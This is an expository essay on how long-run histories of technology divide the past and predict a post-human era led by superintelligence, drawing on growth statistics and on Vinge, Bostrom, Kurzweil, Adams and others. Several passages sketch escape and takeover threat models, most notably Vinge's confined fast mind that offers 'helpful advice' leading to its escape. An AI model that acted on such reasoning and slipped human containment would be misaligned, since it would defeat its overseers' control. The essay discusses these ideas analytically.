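# The post-human era and superintelligence in long-run histories of technology

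## How do long-run histories divide the human past?

Long-run histories of technology treat the human past, from the first stone tools to the present, as one sequence with a few major turning points. Nearly all of them include the beginnings of farming and of machine industry. Some extend the sequence into a future post-human era, in which unenhanced humans no longer lead invention or decide the course of events. In most of these accounts, that era begins with superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The case for such an era rests partly on computing and partly on history. If growth has sped up before and the gaps between turning points have been shrinking, perhaps another turning point is due.

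That argument depends on periodisation, the way a historian divides the past into eras and chooses what marks their boundaries. In the early nineteenth century the Danish antiquarian Christian Jürgensen Thomsen divided prehistory into the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages by the material of its cutting tools. Farming begins partway through his Stone Age, and his Iron Age, strictly speaking, has not ended. The anthropologist Leslie White proposed in 1943 to measure culture by how much energy people harness per head in a year and how efficiently they use it. By that measure bronze hardly matters, and the large breaks come with crops and draught animals and then with coal. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins, writing in 1983, used information instead. He listed pictures, writing, mathematics, printing and then a run of modern devices ending with the computer, but not the plough or the steam engine.

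Economists tend to divide history by growth rates, with a new era beginning when the pace of growth changes. By this measure, farming and industry are the two major breaks, and writing and printing are events within the farming era. The choice of measure also affects what people expect next. People who track computing will look for a better mind, while those who track energy are more likely to look for a new fuel.

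The widest of these accounts belong to big history, a school that tells one story from the Big Bang to the present, usually one of rising complexity. David Christian, a historian of Russia, taught the first course in it in 1989. On that scale, human technology is a late stage in a process that began with the stars, and a further stage after humans seems less strange than it would in the history of a single country. Anthropologists have been warier of single sequences. Lewis Henry Morgan's *Ancient Society* (1877) ranked all peoples on one ladder from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, but from about 1940 a number of American anthropologists rejected such ladders in favour of accounts in which different societies change along different paths.

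### What farming and industry changed

Farming began in south-west Asia around 10,000 BCE, and people in China, the Americas and elsewhere took it up independently over the following millennia. The same land could now feed many more people, who settled in villages and later in towns and states. Economists measure this change using gross world product, the estimated value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled a series of these estimates going back a million years. In his estimates, world output grew by about 0.001% a year between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE, a rate at which it would take almost 60,000 years to double. Between 5000 BCE and 1 CE it grew by about 0.07% a year, doubling roughly every 950 years. Nearly all of that growth came from population, which rose from 5 million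 to 168 million, while average income rose only from $404 to $467 (in 1990 dollars, and the first figure is little more than an assumption).

The industrial revolution began in Britain in the later eighteenth century. Coal and steam took over work that muscle, wind and water had done, and improvement became continual. On Roodman's figures, world output grew by about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.4% a year from 1820 to 1913, and nearly 4% a year from 1950 to 2000, enough to double every eighteen years. This time incomes rose as well as population. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre estimates in *The Maddison Project* (2024) that average income rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its 1820 level. It also found that the world economy as a whole accelerated only after 1820, though some places had grown earlier. The Centre maintains the standard collection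 of such figures, the *Maddison Project Database 2023*, which covers 169 countries and continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison.

### Where the old numbers come from

No one measured gross world product in 1820 or earlier, so Roodman estimates it by multiplying population estimates by estimates of average income. For population before 10,000 BCE, he uses three figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. One of them, a million people in 300,000 BCE, corresponds to 0.012 persons per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres. From 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE he relies on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and from 1500 mostly on Maddison.

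The income data are even sparser. Maddison gives values for the years 1 and 1000 and then from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes an income of $400 a head, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. He fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income moved with population. He notes that this is probably wrong for the period after the Black Death, when Europeans seem to have grown richer, yet average world income in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400. In 1998 the economist Bradford DeLong used a different rule, under which income rises from $404 to $494 over the first millennium CE, whereas in Maddison's figures it falls from $467 to $453. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, calls DeLong's early incomes crude but uses his series anyway. Growth rates in that series span five orders of magnitude, and income errors of this size are too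 small to account for that range.

The population figures are less certain than they look. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones reached the numbers in their 1978 atlas. Sometimes they worked backwards from the first official census. Elsewhere they gave the same growth rate to places they thought were alike (35% of countries have an identical figure for growth between the years 1 and 1000), or estimated how many people an economy of that kind could have fed. On the Maghreb they wrote that "There is really nothing on which to base any calculations before the 19th century", but they printed earlier figures anyway. Their population figures for Burma go back to 400 BCE, although their only sources were a publication based on a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

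For anyone studying the shape of growth, the most serious problem with McEvedy and Jones's estimates is that they defended their low world total for 1 CE by saying it fit an exponential growth curve better. A later researcher who fits a curve to that number is, to some extent, recovering the one McEvedy and Jones already had in mind. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Roodman notes, their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. By Guinnane's count, Maddison changed 23% of the country figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

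Roodman takes his error margins from HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use. They are ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. His estimate of 168 million people in 1 CE therefore has a range of 42 to 294 million. He estimates 265 million for the year 1000, so the population may have grown sixfold over the first millennium, or it may have shrunk.

Records improve in the centuries just before 1800, but estimates still depend heavily on the method used. A historian with enough sources can add up what each branch of the economy produced. Most have to infer output from wages, prices and the share of people living in towns. Van Zanden and Bolt (2021), in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, compared the results for England between 1250 and 1820. Output per head rose by 150% on the direct method and by 50% on the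 indirect one. They suspect that the indirect method understates growth because it leaves out new products and industries. Historians can also disagree about how to interpret a good series. Jack Goldstone compared Holland's income in 1800–07 with its level in the 1590s, found it only 4.4% higher, and concluded that an early burst of growth had not lasted. Van Zanden and Bolt used every year from 1348 to 1807 and defended a steady trend of about 0.2% a year.

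Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the premodern data and judged most of it "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he doubts that anyone can show it had been speeding up for thousands of years before that.

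### Three shapes of growth

To extend figures like these into the future, a forecaster has to choose a shape for the curve. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Logistic growth, or an S-curve, starts fast, then slows and levels off at a limit. The quantities in the table all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 20.

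| Year | Exponential: doubles every 20 years | Hyperbolic: doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2.5… years | Logistic: levels off at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 37.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 4 | no finite value | 3 |
| 100 | 32 | – | 3.95 |

Measurements from years 0 and 20 alone could not distinguish the three growth patterns, but the hyperbolic one grows without limit as year 40 approaches. Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time in years is 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 20 × 2 = 40. Any number of doublings therefore fits inside 40 years. The tenth, which brings the quantity to about a thousand times its starting size, ends two weeks before year 40, and the twentieth, at about a million times, ends twenty minutes before. The size in year *t* is 40/(40 − *t*), and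 the annual growth rate at any moment is the size divided by 40, which gives 2.5% at size 1, 5% at size 2 and 10% at size 4.

Growth can accelerate forever without reaching a final date at which the quantity becomes infinite. If successive doublings took 20, 10, 6⅔ and 5 years, and so on (20 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4...), each would be faster than the last, but their total time would have no upper limit, so the quantity would stay finite in every year. Roodman mentions a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee that behaves this way. Evidence that growth has accelerated is therefore not enough to show that it has been hyperbolic.

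### Two meanings of "singularity"

Year 40 in the table is a mathematical singularity, a date at which an equation's value goes to infinity. No population or economy can be infinite, so the equation must fail by then. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population in 1960, and Roodman fitted a related one to gross world product. Neither equation indicates how it will fail. Growth might surge and then hit a physical limit, it might slow long before the date, or the whole system might collapse.

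In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, an event beyond which he thought our models of the future stop working. This is different from a mathematical singularity, where a growth curve runs to infinity. Either could happen without the other. Engineers might build such a mind after decades of ordinary 3% growth, and von Foerster's population curve runs to infinity without any machines.

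Writers do not always distinguish a singularity in a growth curve, the point where it reaches infinity, from the arrival of superhuman machines. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post about an economy whose doubling time was heading for zero, is subtitled *The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. Using one word for both makes it easy to miss that a curve reaching infinity this century does not show that superhuman machines are coming. The curve would also break if growth slowed. Even if something enormous did happen, showing that machines caused it would take separate evidence about machines.

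An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. It is one possible route to superintelligence, which is a level of ability regardless of how it is reached. Human engineers might build superintelligence over decades without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion might stall before producing it.

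## What does "post-human era" mean?

Writers who forecast a post-human era do not all have the same future in mind. Vernor Vinge meant the time after something on Earth becomes more intelligent than any human. Nick Bostrom means a level of development, which people could in principle reach just by living very long lives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects much the same technology as Vinge but calls the result human. Literary and cultural theorists mostly use "posthuman" to criticize an old idea of what a human being is, rather than to forecast the future. Readers can easily misapply evidence for one of these ideas to another.

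### Vinge: after the arrival of greater minds

Vinge (1993) used the phrase in the title of *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. For Vinge, the era begins with the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and includes whatever follows.

Vinge found a forerunner in a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, reported in an obituary by his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This wording is Ulam's, but he quotes von Neumann directly in the previous sentence, which is about people perhaps losing their curiosity about science. Neither sentence mentions machines.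 Vinge noticed this and thought von Neumann probably had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, a world in which humans were still the most intelligent beings would not be post-human, however advanced its technology. Without superhuman minds, he expected a "glut of technical riches" that nobody would properly absorb, a golden age that would also be the end of progress.

Vinge described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than humans. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human intellect itself. Only the first route is AI in the usual sense. Vinge called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification and thought they were probably easier than AI,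 because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He thought that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer than building intelligent machines, but he became unsure. Enhanced people might form a sinister elite, and they would keep the rivalrous instincts humans evolved over millions of years, which a mind built from scratch might lack. He still thought humans might become their own successors, writing in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) that we may "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans.

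Vinge compared the scale of this change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, in which each variation is tested in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. He still used the comparison fifteen years later in a magazine essay, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*.

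On this scale, farming and industry, the two great breaks in the growth figures, both fall inside a single human era. The comparison is also more about standing than survival. Rabbits, robins and chimpanzees (Vinge's examples) are still here, but they have no say in what happens to the planet. The comparison is rather weak evidence for the speed of the change. Vinge imagined the new era arriving within months or even days, whereas *Homo sapiens* lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone took up farming. He would presumably answer that faster minds set a faster pace. That may be right, but then the argument rests on the speed of the minds, and the history of the animals adds little.

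### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed ours. One, which he called weak superhumanity, is to be human-like but run faster. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of thinking for the prisoner would seem like about five minutes to the masters, and in that time the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape.

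Strong superhumanity requires a different kind of mind, not only a faster one. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce even one human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he guessed that such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

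How foreign the post-human era would be depends a lot on whether superhumanity is weak or strong. A novelist could still write about a world of weak superhumans, since they would have roughly our motives and much more time. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow the Singularity. His argument that no one can safely confine a superhuman mind works even if superhumanity is weak. He needs the strong kind for his more dramatic claim, that the new era would not fit our frame of good and evil because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with slow links between them.

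Vinge thought the human race might die out, and that this might not be the most frightening outcome. He pointed to the ways we use animals. Minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones. Some might do nothing but signal processing, while others might be very like people except for a one-sided devotion to their task that would put them in a mental hospital today. In the pleasant outcomes, humans become their own successors, and those who stay as they are are treated kindly and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters.

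Even the pleasant outcomes bothered Vinge. He thought a mind of fixed capacity that lived for thousands of years would come to resemble a tape loop, so an immortal would have to keep growing, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the person it started as. His term "Post-Human" covers all of these outcomes, so someone who knew the era had begun still wouldn't know whether people would survive in it or how well they would live.

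### Bostrom: a level of development

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, starts from the whole range of possible futures and sorts them into four families. Extinction, in his discussion, is the case where humans die out and nothing meaningful replaces or continues them. A species can also end by turning into something else, and he moves that possibility to a different family. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers over and over, which requires a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced society and too weak to finish off the species. In a plateau, technology stops at today's level or somewhat above it. The remaining family is posthumanity, where technology or the economy reaches a level that radically changes the human condition. For that, at least one of these must hold:

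- There are more than a trillion people.
- Life expectancy is above 500 years.
- Much of the population has mental abilities more than two standard deviations beyond the best any human has now.
- Most people, most of the time, have almost complete control over what their senses receive.
- Humans rarely suffer psychologically.
- Some other change has occurred that is as large or as profound as one of these.

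Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. He also points out that none of it requires anyone to modify human nature directly.

Medicine that kept people at the physical age of twenty would be enough to pass the 500-year lifespan threshold, even if it left their thinking unchanged. Bostrom says that a person who permanently kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. (With a constant yearly risk of death, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so a thousand years corresponds to 0.1% a year and 500 years to 0.2%.) The population threshold of a trillion people is about 150 times the 6.6 billion alive when Bostrom wrote. At 1% growth a year, roughly the rate at the time, reaching it would take about five hundred years, if there were room for that many people.

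The cognitive threshold is much further off. If IQ followed a bell curve even at the extremes, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest score among eight billion people would be about 195. Bostrom's threshold would require a large share of the population to score above about 225, which is higher than any existing test can measure.

The human population has already grown by a larger factor than it would need to reach Bostrom's posthuman threshold of a trillion people. It grew roughly 1,300-fold, from about 5 million when farming began to 6.6 billion, and growing from there to a trillion would take a further 150-fold increase. A forager with a similar list of criteria might have called us posthuman already. Bostrom's paper is openly schematic, so this hardly refutes it, but it does mean that his line between the human and the posthuman condition is a convention rather than a natural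 break in the historical record.

The last item on the list is harder to apply because there is no measure of how profound a change is. Bostrom interprets it broadly. One route to a plateau is for humanity to decide to stop developing technology, and he asks how anyone would enforce that decision everywhere and permanently. Global surveillance or mind control might do it, but these might change life so thoroughly that the result would itself count as posthuman. It is hard to think of a very large change that the definition would exclude.

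Bostrom describes both a gradual and a sudden path to posthumanity, and uses the term "singularity hypothesis" only for the sudden one. He also allows that a civilisation could reach the posthuman condition and later return to the human one. Vinge's era begins with an event, and he does not discuss a way back.

Bostrom also applies the word to individuals. In explaining transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities, he describes posthumans as beings with vastly greater capacities than people have now. Under these two uses, a civilisation of a trillion ordinary people would be posthuman even though none of its members would be.

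### Kurzweil: a merger that stays human

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected people to merge with their technology until no distinction remained between human and machine. Yet he called the resulting world "still human", because he thought that trying to extend our reach past present limits is what makes us human, and merged minds would go on doing that. He accepted that change would come to look like a tear in the fabric of history to unenhanced biological humans. He has since held to the forecast, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes him predicting that we will extend our minds "many millions-fold".

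Vinge would call Kurzweil's merger of people and machines Post-Human, since it is the end point of Vinge's own route to superintelligence through human-computer interfaces. The disagreement is partly about labels. But if being human only means wanting to exceed one's limits, then a sufficiently ambitious machine would count as human even if it had nothing else in common with us. Kurzweil can avoid that result only if the merger really does include people. If machines advance without people, his reason for calling the future human is much weaker.

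### The posthuman of critical theory

The title of the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's best-known book, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), suggests that the change has already happened. The book examines how work on information and computing unsettled the picture of a person as a self-contained, rational mind that owns a body. It also criticizes one replacement for that picture, the idea that a mind is a pattern of information that could leave its body behind. More recently, in *The end of being human*, Hayles has argued that the separation of the human from the artificial is an illusion.

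The philosopher Rosi Braidotti makes a different argument in *The Posthuman* (2013). She says the "Man" of European humanism was taken to describe everybody but left out a great many people. Herbrechter's *Posthumanism* (2011) treats the current attack on "human nature" as the latest phase of a crisis that was always central to humanism. These arguments are about how to understand people, including people today. None of them requires a superintelligence, and faster or slower growth in the world economy would not confirm or refute them.

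Two of their points do cause difficulties for the forecasters. The first concerns uploading, which Bostrom describes as scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running that network on a powerful computer. He says the result would qualitatively reproduce the original mind, and he deliberately sets aside whether the person would survive the procedure. Hayles's objection makes that question hard to set aside, because if thought depends on a body in ways that a scan does not capture, counting uploads might greatly overstate how much of us they preserve.

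The word "unenhanced" is also hard to define. If people have always thought with the help of tools, such as the workstation used by the PhD in Vinge's example or perhaps a clerk's pen and paper, it is unclear who the unenhanced humans are. The idea of a post-human era is usable only if a person with a laptop counts as unenhanced and a person whose brain runs partly on hardware does not, but any line drawn between them will be arbitrary.

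### Who exists, who decides, who invents

Vinge and Bostrom differ on what makes a world post-human. Vinge draws the boundary where greater-than-human minds take over invention, and he expects them to take control too. Bostrom's conditions mostly describe who exists, in what numbers and with what sort of lives. To bring out the disagreement, the table lists who exists, who decides what happens and who does the inventing in four imaginary worlds, and whether each author would count the world as post-human.

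| World | Who exists | Who decides | Who invents | Vinge | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans thrive under superintelligent machines | Humans and machines | Machines | Machines | Yes | Probably |
| Enhanced humans live 600 years | Enhanced humans | Enhanced humans | Enhanced humans | Only if their minds exceed ours | Yes |
| Humans die out, with no successor | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No | No |
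| Machines do all research, humans govern | Humans and machines | Humans | Machines | Yes, if the machines exceed us | Not on that ground alone |

Bostrom's definition is hard to apply to a world ruled by machines because none of its conditions concerns who governs. If "thriving" means that people seldom suffer psychologically, the world qualifies whether or not machines rule it. If it means that people live about as long and as happily as they do in a prosperous country today, the answer depends largely on whether the machines count as part of the population. If they do, there may be a trillion of them, or enough clever ones to pass the cognitive threshold. If they don't, only the open-ended last condition could apply. The world would probably meet that condition, since losing control of the future seems at least as profound a change as living to 500.

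The positions reverse in the case of the 600-year lives. These lives exceed Bostrom's 500-year threshold, so the population meets his definition. It would meet Vinge's only if the enhancement had also produced greater-than-human intelligence, which longer life alone does not do. Unenhanced humans no longer lead, but only because none are left, not because another group displaced them.

Extinction without a successor is literally "post-human", but neither Vinge nor Bostrom uses the term for it. Vinge lists extinction among the possible fates of humanity in the new era, after greater minds have arrived. A plague that killed everyone before then would not begin that era, because someone or something else has to take the lead from humans. The case is harder to classify if machines replace us and carry on. Vinge would clearly call that Post-Human. For Bostrom, it depends on whether the machines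 are a "meaningful" continuation of humanity, and he gives no test for that.

Losing the lead in invention is most clearly different from losing the power to decide when machines do all the research and humans govern. Vinge did not think this arrangement would last, because a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He reports the opposite view from Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought people could keep superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. If Drexler is right, humans could lose the lead in invention but keep the power to decide for a very long time. That would count as post-human if the definition requires either loss, but not if it requires both. The researchers could also be a huge number of machines, each about as able and as quick as a good human scientist. People would then have stopped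 inventing altogether, but Vinge's condition that greater-than-human minds exist would not be met.

A sudden rise in output in long-run growth figures like Roodman's might be weak evidence that something new was doing the inventing. But the figures can't show who makes the decisions, because output could grow tenfold under an elected parliament or under a machine.

### Posthumanity without AI

Several of Bostrom's conditions could come true without artificial intelligence. Holding off ageing would be enough, as would very good virtual reality that most people used most of the time. Safe drugs or other treatments that let people control the brain circuits behind their moods would also be enough if they made psychological suffering rare. Someone who thinks that engineers will never build a thinking machine can therefore still expect posthumanity in this sense, and can even expect biology to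 bring about Vinge's era.

Uploading is a borderline case. The minds would be human in origin but run as software, and Bostrom treats their multiplication as a growth in machine intelligence. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, so there could soon be a trillion persons if there were enough computers to run them. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom imagines an upload that lives through a year of experience in an hour, which is nearly nine thousand times normal speed. That would be weak superhumanity in Vinge's terms, reached without anyone designing an artificial mind. The same essay says that creating superintelligent machines would be the most momentous event in the history of our species, and that artificial minds might dominate the remoter future. Bostrom treats such machines and minds as a likely way into posthumanity but does not include them in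 his definition of it.

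## How did superintelligence come to be named as the next era?

In 1904, before computers existed, the American historian Henry Adams used coal figures to argue that history was accelerating towards a new kind of mind. Sixty years later the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine could be such a mind. Since about 2000, several popular writers have put superintelligence, or something close to it, at the end of a timeline that starts with stone tools or the Big Bang. Most of them drew on historians for the earlier eras and took the next one from computer science.

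### Adams and the coal figures

Adams set out his law in a chapter of his autobiography, which Standard Ebooks reprinted as *A Law of Acceleration*. He measured progress by coal output because nineteenth-century society already did. World coal output, counted as useful power, had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Better engines account for part of that growth, since by 1900 they were getting three to four times more power out of each ton than the engines of 1840 had. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase in power, so the tonnage must have grown 16- to 21-fold, doubling about every fourteen years. As a check, Adams took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years going back. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

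Adams then extended the series backwards, keeping the ten-year doubling as far as 1820. He had no figures for the eighteenth century, so he suggested a doubling every fifty years, or perhaps every twenty-five, and ran the same rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". Before that, change was too slow to measure. Adams was open about these assumptions, remarking that "theory may assume what it likes" until the experts agreed. But the law, which supposedly reached back to the first arrowheads, was based on only about sixty years of coal data.

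Adams moved from coal to thought by analogy. The forces people controlled were multiplying, and he reasoned that the minds trying to understand them would have to keep up. He thought the average mind had already failed to do so by 1850. He expected the American of 2000 to control unlimited power and to "think in complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind", and he thought one more generation of acceleration would require "a new social mind". He didn't claim to know what would happen next. The mind might swing through into a new equilibrium like a comet, burn up like a meteoroid, or reach its limits of growth like a vegetable. Growth of the last kind follows an S-curve, so Adams had noticed the main alternative to his own forecast.

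In a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Henry Adams tried to date the phases of history. He supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. If a mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electric phase would last about 17, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about 4, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted until 2000, thought would reach that limit in about 2025 (the square root of 400 is 20, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5). Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote his expectation that progress would by then resemble "a straight line to infinity".

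The rule behind the date doesn't work, whatever the data, even though the date looks well chosen today. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Taking the square root of 300 years gives an electric phase of about seventeen years, but the same calculation in months takes the square root of 3,600 and gives 60 months, or five years.

The new mind Adams described is also human. He expected the new forces to educate people, and his account includes no thinking machines.

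### The last invention

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the "last invention that man need ever make".

Good's argument does not depend on history. It would be just as strong if the economy had grown at the same rate since the Stone Age, but it is weak if designing better minds gets harder faster than the machines improve. The long-run histories combine Good's machine with a curve like Adams's, and Kurzweil did this most thoroughly.

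### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) begins with two kinds of feedback. People use the tools from one round of innovation to make the next, so each round goes faster. They also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds up progress further.

Kurzweil accepts that each technique follows an S-curve and eventually runs out, and he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He claims that engineers then move to another technique, so that successive S-curves form one continuing climb. In computing he counted five techniques since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. On the scale he used, exponential growth makes a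 straight line, but his line bent upwards because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year when he wrote.

He gives a small model of why. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*. Suppose also that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. Then

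d*W*/d*t* = *kW*

which is ordinary exponential growth at rate *k*. Now let spending on computers, *N*, grow exponentially too. The equation becomes

d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*

and the growth rate, *kN*, itself rises exponentially. That is a double exponential. (The formula Kurzweil prints at this point simplifies to an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is a gentler acceleration, but the curve he fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.) On the fitted curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. A double exponential stays finite on every date, so Kurzweil's Singularity is not a mathematical one, as he says himself.

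The model assumes that its constant *k* never falls, meaning that a new technique always arrives in time to replace the old one, and this is the assumption that most needs an argument. Kurzweil could cite four such replacements in computing, which is decent evidence for that field. He then extends the law to all of technology, and to biological evolution before it, for which nobody has a measure equivalent to calculations per dollar. There he measures the rate of "paradigm shifts" instead, using a chart of milestones. The physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied some of the data, reads the chart as the middle of an S-curve.

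Kurzweil estimates that this broader rate doubles every ten years, and he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to get this figure by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. A much bigger problem than this difference is that "year of progress" has no definition that would lead two people to the same answer.

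### Six epochs

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil fits the law into a history of the universe in six epochs. He defines the epochs by where information is stored. It is stored in the structure of atoms in the first epoch, that of physics and chemistry, in DNA in the second, in neural patterns in the third, and in hardware and software designs in the fourth. Each epoch's machinery produces the next, so DNA produced brains and brains produced technology. He places the start of the Singularity in the fifth epoch, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter throughout the universe for computation.

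Kurzweil's scheme places all human technology so far, from the first stone tool to the data centre, in its fourth epoch. Farming and industry do not start new epochs, so growth data can do little to confirm or refute the scheme.

Kurzweil's inventors are enhanced people. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, because most of their thinking is no longer biological. They would first invent a way to become even more intelligent. Unenhanced humans could not keep up, though in the 2001 essay he expected them to see the new minds as "transcendent servants". As in Adams's account, the human mind makes the jump.

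### Growth as an opening argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) begins with the history of economic growth, then largely puts it aside. In his first chapter he estimates how long humanity took to add enough productive capacity to sustain another million people at subsistence level. Around 5000 BCE it took two centuries, and the modern world economy does it in about ninety minutes. He also reports the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that the economy would double every couple of weeks after another jump in growth as large as those from farming or industry. But he says the case for a machine intelligence revolution need not rely on fitting curves to past growth, and he avoids the word "singularity" because of its connotations.

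Bostrom bases his case on what minds and machines can do, including how much faster electronic circuits are than neurons and how hard it would be to control something cleverer than its makers. For dates he turns to surveys of AI researchers. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the respondents already thought like Kurzweil, which would mean the dates still depend partly on his curves. Bostrom uses history only to show that the pace of human affairs has changed enormously before, so a reader shouldn't dismiss another change just because it sounds strange. In his account, superintelligence would change who is in charge. He compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

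Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relies more on history. In a 2021 series of blog posts, he argued that this could be the most important century ever for humanity. In one post, he argued that today's rate of economic growth cannot continue for many thousands of years, so the present must be an unusual time. His next stage begins when AI systems can do all the work that goes into advancing science and technology, even if no single system is superintelligent. For most of history, people had ideas, ideas produced wealth, and wealth supported more people, who had more ideas. This cycle ended when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems doing research would restart it, because they could be copied like other software.

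Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thought the resulting civilisation might spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years, perhaps with its values fixed near the start. Its members might be AI systems or "digital people", human minds running on computers. On this view, this century matters most because it may be the last in which ordinary humans have the most influence over events.

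### Design, authority and complexity

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark divides history by how much of themselves living things can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution produces both their bodies (hardware) and their behaviour (software). Humans are Life 2.0. We can redesign our software by learning languages and trades, and Tegmark estimates that our synapses hold about 100 terabytes of information, against roughly a gigabyte in our DNA. We cannot redesign our bodies, though he concedes that a person with a pacemaker might be Life 2.1. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well as its software.

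Tegmark's first stage began about four billion years ago and his second about a hundred thousand years ago. The third may begin in the coming century. His definition is the clearest of those discussed here, and it doesn't depend on growth data, because the distinction between the stages would hold even if they had arrived at even intervals. The definition doesn't specify what happens to humans, and Tegmark sketches twelve possible outcomes, including ones in which humans keep a superintelligence captive, live comfortably under its rule, survive in something like a zoo, or die out.

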